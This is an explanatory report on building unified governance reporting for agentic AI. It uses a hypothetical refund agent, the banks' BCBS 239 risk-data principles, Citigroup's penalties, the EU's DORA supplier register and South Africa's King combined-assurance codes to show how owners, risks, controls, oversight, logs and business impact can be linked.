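# Unified reporting for agentic AI: connecting accountability, risk, controls, human oversight, agent behaviour and business impact

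## What agentic AI is and what a unified report must connect

Agentic AI is software, built on an AI model, that plans and carries out actions on behalf of a person or a company. Companies use it to settle customer complaints, change software and process transactions. Any of these actions can go wrong and cost money, and the facts needed to explain what happened are usually spread across separate departments. Unified reporting is meant to connect those facts so that a director or an auditor can trace a loss to the person accountable for it. There is no established standard under that name, so companies have to build their reporting from ideas about corporate control that mostly predate software that acts on its own.

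### An agent that pays refunds

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found differing definitions. Singapore's framework for agentic AI gives a working definition, but also states that there is no consensus. The definition in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* is clear enough for practical purposes. An agent has a model that makes the decisions, tools (functions in other systems that the model can call) and instructions. It runs in a loop in which the model picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next one, until it finishes, hits an error or reaches a limit on the number of turns. OpenAI does not count a simple chatbot as an agent, because the chatbot's model does not control how the work proceeds.

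Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The order was for three items and cost $180, including $40 for the lamp. The agent looks up the order, reads the returns policy, perhaps asks for a photograph, works out how much the customer is owed and uses the payment tool to send the money. A chatbot would explain the returns policy and leave the payment to a clerk.

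No programmer wrote that sequence down, and with the next customer the agent might look at past orders first or skip the photograph. OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of work that suits agents, because it involves many exceptions and judgement calls that fixed rules handle badly. But because the agent chooses its steps case by case, it is hard to approve in advance.

### Why approval before launch is not enough

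A conventional refund program gives the same answer to the same case every time, so a test result holds until somebody changes the code. An AI agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail it in the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the same tasks five times each, with the setting that controls randomness at zero wherever the model allowed it. The paper scores consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, but only 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. Consistency was low across all the models, including those from mid-2026, and agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run.

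One of the two test sets resembles the refund desk. It simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings, process cancellations and issue refunds. The researchers used the 26 tasks whose answer keys other researchers had verified. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing the meaning. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Order matters for payments, because an identity check can't stop a refund that has already been sent.

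*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) similarly observes that an agent operating a computer can behave differently from run to run, even when the task is well specified, possibly because it follows a different plan each time.

These results warrant some caution because Rabanser and colleagues used two test sets, with one software wrapper for each, and had an AI model judge the violations. The newest models broke the rules markedly less often than older ones, and severe violations were rare. A retailer could therefore reasonably conclude that its agent will handle most refunds correctly, but it can't tell from one clean run before launch which refunds the agent will get wrong.

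The agent may also change after approval. Serine (2026), in *Is the Three Lines Model Still Valid in the Agentic Era?*, points out that controls an auditor tested in January may no longer describe the system in April if the vendor has updated the model in between. Serine, who co-founded KLA Digital, draws on compliance experience rather than data, but little data is needed to support this point.

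Supervision therefore has to continue while the agent works. OpenAI advises companies to rate each tool by factors such as reversibility and financial impact, and to bring in a person for high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, until confidence in the agent grows. According to *Board oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), from the accounting firm KPMG, oversight tends to change as reliability improves. At first a person approves each decision ("human in the loop"), and later people watch the system and step in when something falls outside set limits ("human on the loop"). After that change, nobody checks payments within those limits as the agent makes them, and the company can learn about them only from its records.

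### Six links and the departments that hold them

A full account of the refund agent has six parts. The departments in the last column are typical, and companies differ.

| Link | For the refund agent | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner: the named person who answers for the agent's use and results | The head of customer service | The business unit that uses the agent |
| Risk: an event that could cause harm, with a rating and a treatment | The agent pays too much, or pays a fraudster | The risk department, in its risk register |
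| Control: a measure that prevents, detects or corrects such an event | Refunds above $200 need a person's approval | Compliance or internal control |
| Human oversight: people's review, approval, correction or stopping of the agent's actions | Staff approve large refunds and check a sample of small ones | Customer service operations |
| Agent log: the time-stamped record of steps, tool calls, approvals and results | The order lookup, the policy text, the payment call | Engineering, or the software vendor |
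| Business impact: the gains, costs and losses that the agent's actions cause | Staff time saved, money overpaid, customers kept or lost | Finance |

Companies struggle to fill in the top row, even though it needs only a name. *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (Gibson, 2026) reports an IBM survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries of Europe and the Middle East. Nearly all (98%) had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but they disagreed about who was responsible when an AI agent caused a bad outcome. Only 17% gave the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. A company can therefore make its board responsible for AI in general without making anyone responsible for a specific system such as the refund agent.

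### Three lines and three kinds of report

Large companies already have a scheme for dividing this sort of work. The three lines model comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. The IIA presented its 2020 version as an update of the older "three lines of defense", and according to The IIA's *Statements of Position* it replaced that version on 8 July 2026. The core structure has stayed the same. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, sets it out:

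- The first line is management and operations. These people run the business and own its risks from day to day.
- The second line consists of specialists in risk, compliance and similar fields, who advise, monitor and challenge the first.
- The third line is internal audit. It gives an independent opinion on whether the rest works, reports to the board and takes no management decisions.

Serine would give each line specific tasks for agents. The head of customer service states where the agent stops and a person must decide. Compliance decides what evidence staff must keep and sets thresholds, such as how far the agent's behaviour may drift before a review starts. Auditors trace selected finished cases from the customer's message to the payment. A policy that only promises a "human in the loop" meets none of these requirements.

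Boards receive three kinds of report from this arrangement. Governance reporting covers who approved the agent, what it may do, and who can switch it off. Risk reporting covers what could go wrong and whether the danger is growing, often through risk indicators, which are measured quantities with a threshold that signals trouble. Assurance reporting gives an opinion on whether the board can believe the other two. That opinion must come from someone who did not produce what is being examined, and its value depends mostly on this independence. For example, a statement that refund errors are below the threshold is risk reporting. If auditors then recalculate a sample of refunds and report a different error rate, that is assurance.

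All three kinds of report need many of the same facts about the agent, so it makes sense to collect those facts once. The opinions should stay separate, because a risk department that vouches for its own register doesn't give the board an independent second opinion. For this reason, the IIA encourages the lines to coordinate but insists on safeguards wherever the head of internal audit also takes on second-line duties.

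### One wrong refund

In the lamp example, the agent refunds the whole $180 order when the customer was due only $40. The refund is under the $200 limit, so nobody has to approve it.

The agent log records the order lookup, the policy text and the payment call under a run number. The run looks successful to an engineer because the payment tool returned no error. The payment system gives the transaction its own number and does not store the run number. Finance adds the $180 to the month's returns. Returns are up, but an analyst cannot tell whether more lamps are arriving broken or the agent is overpaying.

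Two weeks later, a reviewer spot-checks this conversation and marks the refund as too high. The mark goes into the customer service system under a ticket number and slightly raises the override rate, the share of reviewed agent decisions that a person rejects or changes. The risk department does not see the mark. Its register has an entry called "AI errors in customer service", which was rated medium in the spring and does not mention any particular agent. Compliance has tested the approval limit and correctly passed it, because no refund above $200 went out without a signature. The project manager named on the launch approval has moved to another job.

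Every department's record is accurate, but the records don't connect. The run number is lost at the payment, and the review never reaches the risk register. The register doesn't list the agent either, so it shows no current owner. A patient investigator could reconstruct this one case by matching names, times and amounts, but nobody will do that for forty thousand refunds. The actual fault is that the agent mishandles orders with several items, and this only becomes visible across many refunds.

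### A shared record is more than a dashboard

A dashboard would not have helped the retailer's directors much. It might have shown 12 agents in use, three medium risks, all controls passed, an override rate of 2% and returns up 9%. Even if each figure were right, the directors couldn't have told whether the override rate was related to the rise in returns, because the dashboard wouldn't have linked them. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a briefing for boards, lists dashboards that bring together findings from all three lines among the benefits of AI for assurance work. The value of such a dashboard depends on how the underlying data are connected.

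A shared record is the linked data on each agent that all departments use for their reports. In the retailer's case, the payment would carry the run number, and the run would be linked to the agent, the version of its instructions and the reviewer's mark. The agent's own entry would list its current owner, its risks and the controls for each risk. An analyst could then find out how much the agent has overpaid on orders with several items since its instructions last changed, and who has the authority to pause it. Here, a unified report means one that covers all six links and is produced from such a record. A reader can test whether a report is unified by picking any figure in it and trying to trace it to the individual cases behind it.

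Linking the data can make errors harder to detect. A mismatch between departments that keep separate books signals a possible error. If they all draw on one record, a mistake made at entry appears in the same form in every report, so agreement between departments is no longer evidence that the entry is correct. Auditors would still want an outside source to check the record against, such as the bank's own statement of payments.

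### What NIST and ISO supply

The *AI Risk Management Framework* is one of two general schemes for managing AI risk that come up often in this field. The United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released it in January 2023 for voluntary use. It groups the work under four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the setting and its risks, "measure" covers the assessment of those risks, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about them. NIST is now revising the framework. *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a practitioner's guide, traces the revision to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and describes the four functions as intact.

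ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews through which an organisation runs its AI. Outside auditors can certify an organisation against it, but not against NIST's framework. An unofficial reference page, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, calls the standard the framework's "certifiable complement".

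Together, the two schemes give a company good reasons to name owners, assess risks and keep documents, but neither specifies a report that traces one agent from its owner to its business impact. A company could follow both and end up with six well-kept documents that share no identifier. NIST's newer work on agents may help indirectly with the missing identifier. The law firm Pillsbury describes that work as centred on interoperability, identity management and security controls, and a shared record would need a reliable identity for each agent as its key.

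### What boards hear and what departments share

Surveys give weak evidence of how far companies are from any of this. Several come from firms that sell audit software or advice, and most of the survey questions are about AI or risk management in general rather than agents.

In its *2025 Public Company Board Practices Oversight Survey* (2025), the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body, asked which AI oversight activities boards had performed. Of 146 respondents, 62% had set aside time for the full board to discuss AI, 23% had conducted an audit to find out where the company was using it, and 6% (nine respondents) had established metrics for management reporting. Among private companies, NACD (2025) found that 15% had established such metrics, or ten out of 65. The question covered only what boards themselves had done, so boards that receive AI figures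 chosen by management would not count, and the share that see some figures is probably higher. But a board that has not decided what it wants to measure will probably find it hard to notice what is missing. NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026) still found gaps between how boards discuss risk and the information they need.

Protiviti, a consulting firm, and BoardProspects surveyed 772 board members and senior executives worldwide, according to TechIntelPro. Content Engine's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* gives the overall share in its title. The share discussing AI at every meeting was 63% among organisations reporting high returns on AI and 13% among those reporting low returns. Protiviti's chief executive takes this as a sign that board attention helps AI produce returns, but it could equally be that boards discuss AI more when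 projects are going well.

In the IBM survey, eight in ten executives said that an AI-related incident had come before their board or senior management in the past year, though only 40% of those organisations cited a change to AI governance policy in response. Just 37% had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance. IBM sells AI governance software, so it has a commercial interest in finding such gaps. Even taken at face value, the answers don't show whether a board could trace an incident to a cause. A board may also divide AI oversight among committees rather than consider it as a whole. In PwC's example, the audit committee oversees AI risk and model governance, while the compensation committee oversees the effects on the workforce.

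The software company Wolters Kluwer has published two sets of figures on how far departments share their data. Wolters Kluwer (2025) surveyed 850 audit and assurance professionals and reported that 64% of organisations maintain multiple risk libraries. Wolters Kluwer (2026) announced a survey of nearly 2,000 professionals in which 34% still used separate assurance reporting for each function and 16% delivered fully integrated reports to executives and the board. The 2026 survey consisted of four live polls of the audience at a webinar promoting integrated assurance, so its respondents had already shown an interest in the subject. The IIA repeats other results of this survey in its August 2026 briefing.

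The better source is The IIA's *Collaboration Without Compromise*, which its research foundation produced with the accounting firm Baker Tilly and, again, Wolters Kluwer's audit software business. More than 3,000 internal audit and risk professionals responded between September and November 2025, and 72% said their organisation used the three lines model. Only the 1,853 respondents whose organisation has a separate risk management function received the questions about sharing. Of these, about four in ten said risk management and internal audit share risk registers, and about one in four said they share risk management software, which is narrower than a common platform for the whole company.

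Another question in the same survey, and the closest to the case of the broken lamp, asked how internal audit and risk management work together on seven activities. It drew 1,752 answers. Respondents described mostly separate work, with some exchange of information or results. No more than 13% reported joint work on any one activity. The two functions had the least contact when handling risk events, or incidents, where 26% of respondents reported no collaboration.

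## Banks' attempt to unify their risk data after 2008

Large banks had a version of the retailer's problem long before AI agents existed. They kept detailed records of what customers owed them, but in systems that shared no identifiers. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, many could not quickly work out how much they stood to lose if one borrower failed. Bank supervisors responded in 2013 with principles for collecting and reporting risk data, known as BCBS 239. The principles are a close precedent for a shared record, and banks have been slow to meet them.

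### Why banks could not add up their exposures

An exposure is an amount that a bank could lose, for example because a customer fails to repay. A large bank's total exposure to one customer was hard to work out because the bank was a group of legally separate companies in many countries, each with several lines of business. Over the years, these units had acquired their own software and their own ways of numbering customers. This did little harm in ordinary times, when staff needed data only on their own line of business. But in a crisis, the board needed to know how much the whole group would lose if a particular company failed, and often no single system contained that figure.

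Many banks could not produce such totals quickly and accurately, according to the Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013). The Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from around the world, called this one of the most significant lessons of the crisis. In 2009, a European Union inquiry led by Jacques de Larosière had already named the availability and quality of data among the crisis's underlying causes, according to the Dutch professional magazine Compact. Managers who did not know where their largest exposures lay could not start reducing them, although bad loans would have hurt the banks even with perfect systems.

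### One customer under two numbers

Suppose a bank limits its exposure to any one customer to $100 million. Its lending and trading systems both hold records on a company called Harbour Steel.

| System | Customer number | Amount at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | 4417 | $70 million |
| Trading | HSTEEL-02 | $50 million |
| Actual exposure to Harbour Steel | | $120 million |

A report sorted by customer number shows one customer as two, both well under the limit, when the bank is actually $20 million over it. The grand total is still correct because the report counts every dollar once, so an accountant who checks it against the books will find nothing wrong. The error is only in the total for each customer, which is what the limit applies to.

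To match its records, the bank needs one identifier for each company and a record of which companies belong to the same group. Matching by name would be unreliable because it could miss a subsidiary that has a different name from its parent but would probably fail along with it, and it could merge two unrelated companies with similar names. In 2013 the Basel Committee pointed to a project then under way to create the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a code that identifies each party to a financial transaction worldwide. The retailer's refund payments lack a similar link because they carry no run number.

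### What the principles require

BCBS 239 has 14 principles, 11 for banks and three for their supervisors. Banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system had to comply first, by January 2016. The table lists the requirements that matter most for a shared record, with an equivalent of each for the refund agent.

| Requirement | What a bank must do | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
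| Ownership | Make people in the business and in IT responsible for the quality of each set of data | The head of customer service keeps the agent's entry correct, including the name of its owner |
| Common identifiers | Use single identifiers or consistent names for companies, customers and accounts | One number for the agent and one for each run, which the payment also carries |
| Accuracy | Control risk data as strictly as accounting data and compare them with their sources | Staff compare logged refunds with the bank's statement of payments |
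| Completeness | Capture all material exposures, and identify and explain any gaps | The record covers every agent, including any that a department bought on its own |
| Timeliness | Produce totals as fast as the risk can change, and faster in a crisis | Overpayments show up within days, before the month's accounts close |
| Adaptability | Answer unplanned questions, such as the exposure to a list of countries on a given date | An analyst can total the overpayments on orders with several items since the last change of instructions |
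| Reports suited to their readers | Give each reader the right amount of detail, and check periodically that it is useful | Directors see the trend and the owner, and engineers see single runs |

A footnote to the principles allows a bank to keep several data models instead of rebuilding everything as one database, provided that robust automated procedures reconcile them, which means comparing the figures and explaining the differences. A company could therefore let customer service, finance and engineering keep their own systems, as long as those systems use the same identifiers.

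The departments would also have to define their terms the same way. The Committee wants each bank to have a "dictionary" of concepts. Without one, customer service might count a refund when the agent approves it while finance counts it when the money leaves the account, and their totals for March would differ even though neither had made a mistake.

The Committee expects banks to achieve both speed and accuracy, even though the two can conflict. It accepts trade-offs only in exceptional circumstances, such as an urgent question about a new risk, and decision-makers must then know the limitations of the information they receive. Staff may occasionally use expert judgement to fill gaps in the data, but they must document it so that others can review it.

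The board is also responsible for deciding what risk information it needs and for telling management when the reports fall short. Few boards in the NACD survey had set metrics for reports on AI, so most would have to start by setting them.

Finally, an independent team, separate from the internal auditors, must validate the whole process so that the second and third lines of defence remain distinct.

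### Compliance since the 2016 deadline

The Basel Committee warned in 2013 that banks might slow this work as memories of the crisis faded, because it needs large investments and may only pay off in the long term. In March 2017, more than a year after the deadline, the Committee reported that only one bank fully complied, according to the trade publication A-Team Insight. In April 2020 it found that no bank did. *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), which uses data from June 2022, puts the number at two out of 31. No principle had been fully implemented by all the banks.

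The count of two fully compliant banks out of 31 understates how well the banks did. Supervisors rated each bank from 1 to 4 on each principle, and a bank that needed only minor work on a single principle did not count as fully compliant. Most ratings were 3 or 4.

More worryingly, the average ratings for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of reports fell between 2019 and 2022, and one bank dropped to the lowest mark on governance. The decline may be partly because some supervisors had begun to examine banks more intrusively and the pandemic exposed weaknesses that earlier reviews might have missed.

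The Basel Committee attributed the delays partly to old, fragmented systems and manual work, and partly to management. Many banks' programmes had too little money, too narrow a scope or too little attention from the board. Several banks underestimated how much their projects depended on one another. Others extended their programmes to more subsidiaries, new kinds of risk and financial reporting, which delayed completion. Supervisors mostly sent follow-up letters or ordered independent reviews, and very rarely restricted a bank's business or demanded extra capital. Some countries never made the principles binding.

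Banks also tended to rate themselves more favourably than their supervisors did. Some considered themselves fully compliant while running repair programmes that would take years, usually because they read the principles narrowly and treated their wider data problems as separate. This is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which companies rate their own AI governance.

Some banks made progress. One appointed owners at every stage its data pass through and made them responsible for answering questions about what the figures mean and fixing any errors. A committee under the chief executive reviewed the project every month. The Committee presents this approach as an illustration and does not rank it above other banks' methods, but the approach addresses the weak ownership that the review found elsewhere.

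More recent evidence suggests that the old problems remain. The Basel Committee's January newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026), reports that banks still find it difficult to trace a figure from its final use back to its origin, though it gives no new count of compliant banks. The ability to trace figures this way is also the test of whether a report on agents is unified. Some banks still struggle to answer unplanned questions, particularly in a crisis. Banks hope that AI will help with this work, though the Committee described its adoption as still in the early stages. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, observed in April that the work was still unfinished ten years after the deadline.

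The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has reached much the same view. It published a guide to risk data in May 2024. *Pressure builds for EU banks to rapidly improve their risk data capabilities*, a page by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, quotes the ECB on the "persistent lack of progress". The ECB released the results of its 2025 review with an announcement that it would renew its focus on long-standing deficiencies in risk reporting and the systems behind it. A summary of that review by the consultancy iason notes improvements in governance and risk management but lists risk data among the remaining structural weaknesses.

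### Citigroup's penalties

In October 2020 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, acted against Citigroup and its subsidiary Citibank, partly over problems of this kind. They issued consent orders, which are legally binding orders that a bank agrees to accept. According to Citigroup's *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2020), the orders required plans to improve risk management, compliance, data quality and internal controls, and Citibank agreed to pay $400 million. Because the orders covered more than data quality, it is impossible to say how much of the payment was for poor data.

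The second round of penalties had more to do with data. In July 2024 the OCC (2024) fined Citibank another $75 million for violating the 2020 order and for lacking processes to monitor how data problems affected its reports to regulators. The OCC had classed the original deficiencies as "unsafe or unsound practices", according to its *Consent Order* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Citigroup Sheds a Regulatory Penalty on Risk and Compliance* (2025) reports that the 2024 fines, including the Federal Reserve's, came to almost $136 million. Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, conceded that the bank had not moved quickly enough on data quality, according to Banking Exchange's *Citibank fined 136 million over unresolved data issues*.

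In 2024 the OCC also amended its 2020 order to require Citigroup to show that it was putting enough resources into the repairs. The OCC (2025) withdrew that amendment in December 2025. Citigroup said in *Citi Statement on OCC Removal of Amendment to Consent Order* (2025) that most of its improvement programmes were at or near their targets, but the 2020 orders stayed in force (American Banker, *Citi exits 2024 enforcement action*). By October 2026 the bank hoped to submit an internal audit by the first quarter of 2027 to persuade regulators to lift them, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026).

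Reuters then reported a new error: Citigroup had recorded some trades incorrectly and so understated the risk-weighted assets of its European trading unit by $35 billion (Butcher, *This could be good news for Citi people*, 2026). Risk-weighted assets, a bank's holdings adjusted for risk, determine how much capital it must have. Citigroup put more capital into the unit and said that it had met the regulatory minimum throughout. Sheila Bair, a former head of the US deposit insurer, did not consider the error huge for a bank of that size but expected it to complicate the exit from the orders, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*英国子公司低估风险资产350亿美元 花旗(C.US)解除美国监管限制之路蒙阴影*, 2026). In December the regulators reportedly told the bank that they would keep the orders until it made more progress (PYMNTS, *US Regulators Keep Citi Under Consent Orders Due to Data Reporting Issues*, 2026).

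Common identifiers would probably not have prevented the $35 billion error. It reportedly arose because the bank used an internal risk model instead of a standard one that regulators had approved. A bank can trace every figure to its source and still get the wrong total if it applies the wrong method.

### The EU's register of technology suppliers

Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has also required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with outside suppliers of IT services. The register links suppliers to contracts, and contracts to the business functions that depend on them. A supervisor can use it to find out which functions would stop if a supplier failed, much as a bank asks what it would lose if Harbour Steel failed. DORA also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, but the register itself records only dependencies.

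AFME's *DORA Register of Information* (2025), a position paper, describes the register as one of the hardest parts of the law because it has so many data fields. AFME represents the financial firms that have to fill in the register, so it has an interest in a shorter form. Still, people who must complete so many fields will be tempted to enter something meaningless in some of them.

Supervisors officially collected the registers for the first time in 2025. According to the law firm PwC Legal (2026), they used the data between April and November of that year to identify the suppliers critical to the financial system. The European Banking Authority (EBA), one of the supervisors, confirms that they designated 19 suppliers as critical. EBA staff now lead the oversight of those suppliers. No single firm's register could have produced that list, because each firm knows only its own contracts.

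For the 2026 round, the EBA added a check on the content of the registers to address data quality problems. According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Reporting Registers of Information*, firms filed their registers in March and had to pass the technical checks, and the new check was due in April. The page gives two examples of entries the new check would catch, a supplier named "not applicable" and a code for a supplier's ultimate parent company that consists of the word "DUMMY" between two rows of nines.

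The dummy code matters because a supervisor needs to know the parent company to see that two suppliers belong to the same group. Otherwise the supervisor could count them as independent, just as the bank counted Harbour Steel twice. A company that makes "accountable owner" a compulsory field for each agent should expect some dummy entries too, and check that the person named exists and still holds the job.

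A bank that rents an AI agent from a software vendor would normally have to list the contract in its register. A supervisor could then see that the bank depends on the vendor, but not what the agent had done.

### Exposure has a unit and agent risk has none

A retailer could adopt much of what the banks were told to do without special knowledge of AI. It needs owners, common identifiers, agreed definitions and an outside source to check against. Unlike the banks, it can number its agents and their runs from the first day. That advantage shrinks once the agents start work, because they act through the retailer's existing order and payment systems, and somebody has to change those systems to store the run numbers.

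The banks' arithmetic is harder to copy, because the risks of an agent have no common unit. A bank can add $70 million and $50 million because both are dollars it could lose if the same customer failed. If the refund agent overpays one customer and reveals another's address, a director learns very little from a total of "two incidents". Many risk registers rate risks from 1 to 5, but a sum of these scores has no clear meaning, because a risk with a score of 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as one with a score of 2.

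Banks have a milder form of this problem. The Basel Committee required them to make clear how each system calculated its totals, but did not require them to express every kind of risk in one unit. A company could similarly report its agents' overpayments in dollars and their privacy breaches by the number of people affected, without combining the two into one score.

Even figures in the same unit may not be comparable. Suppose one agent has an override rate of 2% and another has 10%. If reviewers chose the first agent's cases at random but looked only at complaints about the second, the second agent may well be more reliable. The report has to state how the reviewers chose the cases.

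An agent's identity is also less stable than a company's. A company keeps its legal entity identifier (LEI) and its debts when it replaces its managers, whereas a vendor can replace the model behind an agent without changing the agent's name. An agent's identifier therefore has to include the versions of its model and instructions, and the dates each version was in use.

The amount at risk is also harder to know in advance than with a loan, where the contract states how much the bank has lent. The retailer's $200 limit caps each unapproved refund, but not the number of refunds. Over forty thousand refunds, the agent could pay out up to $8 million without approval. If it overpaid on 1% of them by $140 each, as it did with the lamp, the loss would be $56,000. The retailer can calculate the $8 million maximum before launch, but it has to measure the agent's errors while the agent works to find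 out whether the $56,000 estimate is realistic.

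## Combined assurance in South Africa and the independence of auditors

The retailer can measure its agent's errors only if someone checks the refunds, and the board needs a reason to trust whoever checks them. Customer service, compliance and the auditors already do some checks, but without coordination they may all test the same convenient control and leave other risks unchecked. Combined assurance coordinates these checks so that together they cover a company's main risks. South Africa put the idea into its corporate governance code in 2009. Combined assurance can threaten auditors' independence, because auditors who help to organise a company's checks and records may later have to judge them.

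### From King III to King V

South Africa's King codes are recommendations to boards, named after Mervyn King, the former judge who led the committee that wrote the first code. King III, published in 2009, recommended that audit committees ensure their companies applied a combined assurance model. It grouped assurance providers into management, internal providers such as internal audit, and external providers such as the firm that audits the accounts.

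King IV widened the model in 2016. Its longer list of providers included fraud examiners, safety assessors, actuaries and regulators' inspectors. King IV also extended the purpose of assurance to the information a company uses for its own decisions. Most reports on AI agents would contain this kind of information, since few companies publish their agents' error rates.

The current version, King V, came out on 31 October 2025 and applies to financial years starting on or after 1 January 2026, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *King V Report*. *King V* (Joffe and Kassen, 2025), a note for a law firm's clients, describes the new version as a refinement of King IV rather than an overhaul.

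Under the Institute of Directors in South Africa's *King V Code on Corporate Governance for South Africa 2025* (2025), the board should make sure that the combined assurance model covers the organisation's significant risks. The model can draw on line managers, risk and compliance specialists, internal auditors, external auditors, specialists such as actuaries and fraud examiners, and regulatory inspectors. A small company doesn't need all of them. Under the code's "apply and explain" approach, organisations apply its principles but may adapt the recommended practices if they explain why.

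Including line managers on this list stretches the meaning of assurance. The head of customer service runs the refund agent, so they can't give an independent opinion on it. King V uses the looser term "assurance-related activities", and its call for freedom from bias applies only to those who provide assurance as a service. A board that counts six sources of assurance about its agent may therefore have only three or four independent opinions.

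The recommendations on AI come under a different principle, on data and technology. The board should ensure clear accountability for the "decisions, actions, outputs and outcomes" of AI. People should be able to oversee and override automated systems to a degree that matches the risk. If a company uses outside technology, it should set minimum requirements for the assurance that the supplier gives about its own controls. The board should also consider periodic assurance on how the organisation uses technology.

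These recommendations suit the refund agent well, although the code does not cover agents specifically. It also does not specify who should check an AI system or how often. The company has to decide this itself, usually with an assurance map.

### An assurance map for the refund agent

An assurance map is a table with risks as rows and assurance providers as columns. The IIA's *Global Practice Guide* (2025), on working with other assurance providers, advises internal auditors to document how much assurance each provider gives over each area of risk. The retailer's map might look like this:

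| Risk | Customer service | Compliance | Internal audit | External auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refund above $200 goes out without approval | Approves each one | Tests the limit every quarter | Tests the limit every year | Tests the limit for the annual accounts |
| The agent overpays on orders with several items | Spot-checks a few conversations | None | None | None |
| The agent pays a fraudster | Reviews flagged accounts | Reviews fraud figures every month | None | None |
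| The agent reveals one customer's address to another | None | Tests privacy controls every year | None | None |
| The vendor replaces the model without notice | None | None | None | None |

The top row shows duplicated work, since compliance and two sets of auditors all test the $200 limit and correctly pass it. But only the people who run the agent might notice that it pays $180 for a $40 lamp. Nobody checks for a change of model. The external auditor's blanks are reasonable because the $56,000 a year the agent might overpay would probably be too small to distort a large retailer's accounts.

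Suppose the retailer's internal audit team spends ten days a year testing the limit. It could instead spend two days confirming that compliance tests the limit properly, and use the other eight to recalculate refunds on orders with several items. For the bottom row, the retailer could require the vendor to announce model changes, and could rerun a set of old refund cases after each one.

The gaps in a map like this depend on how finely the company divides its risks. If the retailer used the single entry from its risk register, "AI errors in customer service", every column would be filled. The board also can't tell from a filled cell whether the check is any good.

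Adding checks also helps less when they use the same data. Suppose three reviewers each miss a given fault 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the probability that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But suppose the agent log lacks the information needed to detect one fault in ten, for example because it omits the number of items in the order. All three reviewers then miss those faults however careful they are, and the overall probability rises to 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.008), or about 11%. A fourth reviewer using the same log would only reduce it to about 10%.

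A shared record makes such common blind spots more likely. The map should therefore state what data each check relies on. For each main risk, at least one check should use a source outside the record, such as a call to the customer.

### When auditors may rely on other people's checks

Internal auditors have a professional duty to coordinate in this way. Standard 9.5 of the Global Internal Audit Standards, which The IIA quotes in its briefing for boards, states that the head of internal audit "must coordinate" with other providers and consider relying on their work. The reasons given in the standard are that coordination reduces duplication and makes gaps more visible, as the map illustrates. The previous standard, set out in The IIA's *Implementation Guide 2050*, stated only that the head of internal audit "should" share information and coordinate.

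Coordination is now compulsory, but internal auditors still have to judge whether to rely on other teams' work. IIA-Australia's *Factsheet* says that before relying on compliance's tests, an internal auditor has to decide whether there is enough evidence that the tests are sound and whether to repeat some of them. For example, the auditor could redo 20 of compliance's 100 tests of the approval limit. If the results match, the auditor can confirm that compliance is doing the job and need not audit the limit again. If they don't, the map overstates the assurance that compliance provides over the limit.

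The auditor is still accountable if the tests turn out to be wrong. ACCA, an accountants' association, explains in a commentary on the older standard that the head of internal audit remains ultimately responsible for internal audit's conclusions.

The fuller version, in which departments integrate their services and processes as well as coordinating them, is optional. The IIA calls it "a more mature form of coordination" and leaves its design to each organisation. It also cites a warning from the accounting firm PwC that combined assurance is a long-term capability and shouldn't be used to cut costs. A finance director could see four checks on the $200 limit in the retailer's map and cancel two of them. The gaps in the other rows would remain unless the time saved was spent on them.

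### Auditors who help to build the record

Relying on the compliance team's tests doesn't make an internal auditor responsible for them. Helping to design the shared record is a greater risk to the auditor's independence, because the auditor may later have to give an opinion on whether the record is right.

Suppose an internal auditor joins the design team and proposes that the record should count a refund as wrong when a customer complains about it. This definition sounds sensible and is easy to apply, but it misses most overpayments because customers seldom complain about receiving too much money. A year later, the same auditor recalculates the error rate from the record, gets the same figure and reports to the board that it is accurate. The arithmetic is correct but the definition is bad, and the auditor, who is best placed to challenge it, also proposed it.

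Keeping auditors out of the design altogether also has a drawback, because they know several departments and have seen how records fail. Without their advice, the retailer might build a system that doesn't store what an auditor needs to trace a payment, and adding this later would be expensive. The IIA holds that auditors can be independent of management without being completely isolated from it.

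The usual protections for auditors' independence concern internal audit's place in the organisation. Under King V, for example, the head of internal audit isn't a member of executive management and reports on audit matters to the chair of the audit committee. An outside reviewer examines the quality of the audit department at least every five years. These rules make it harder for the head of customer service to suppress an awkward finding, but they do little about an auditor's attachment to a definition he or she wrote.

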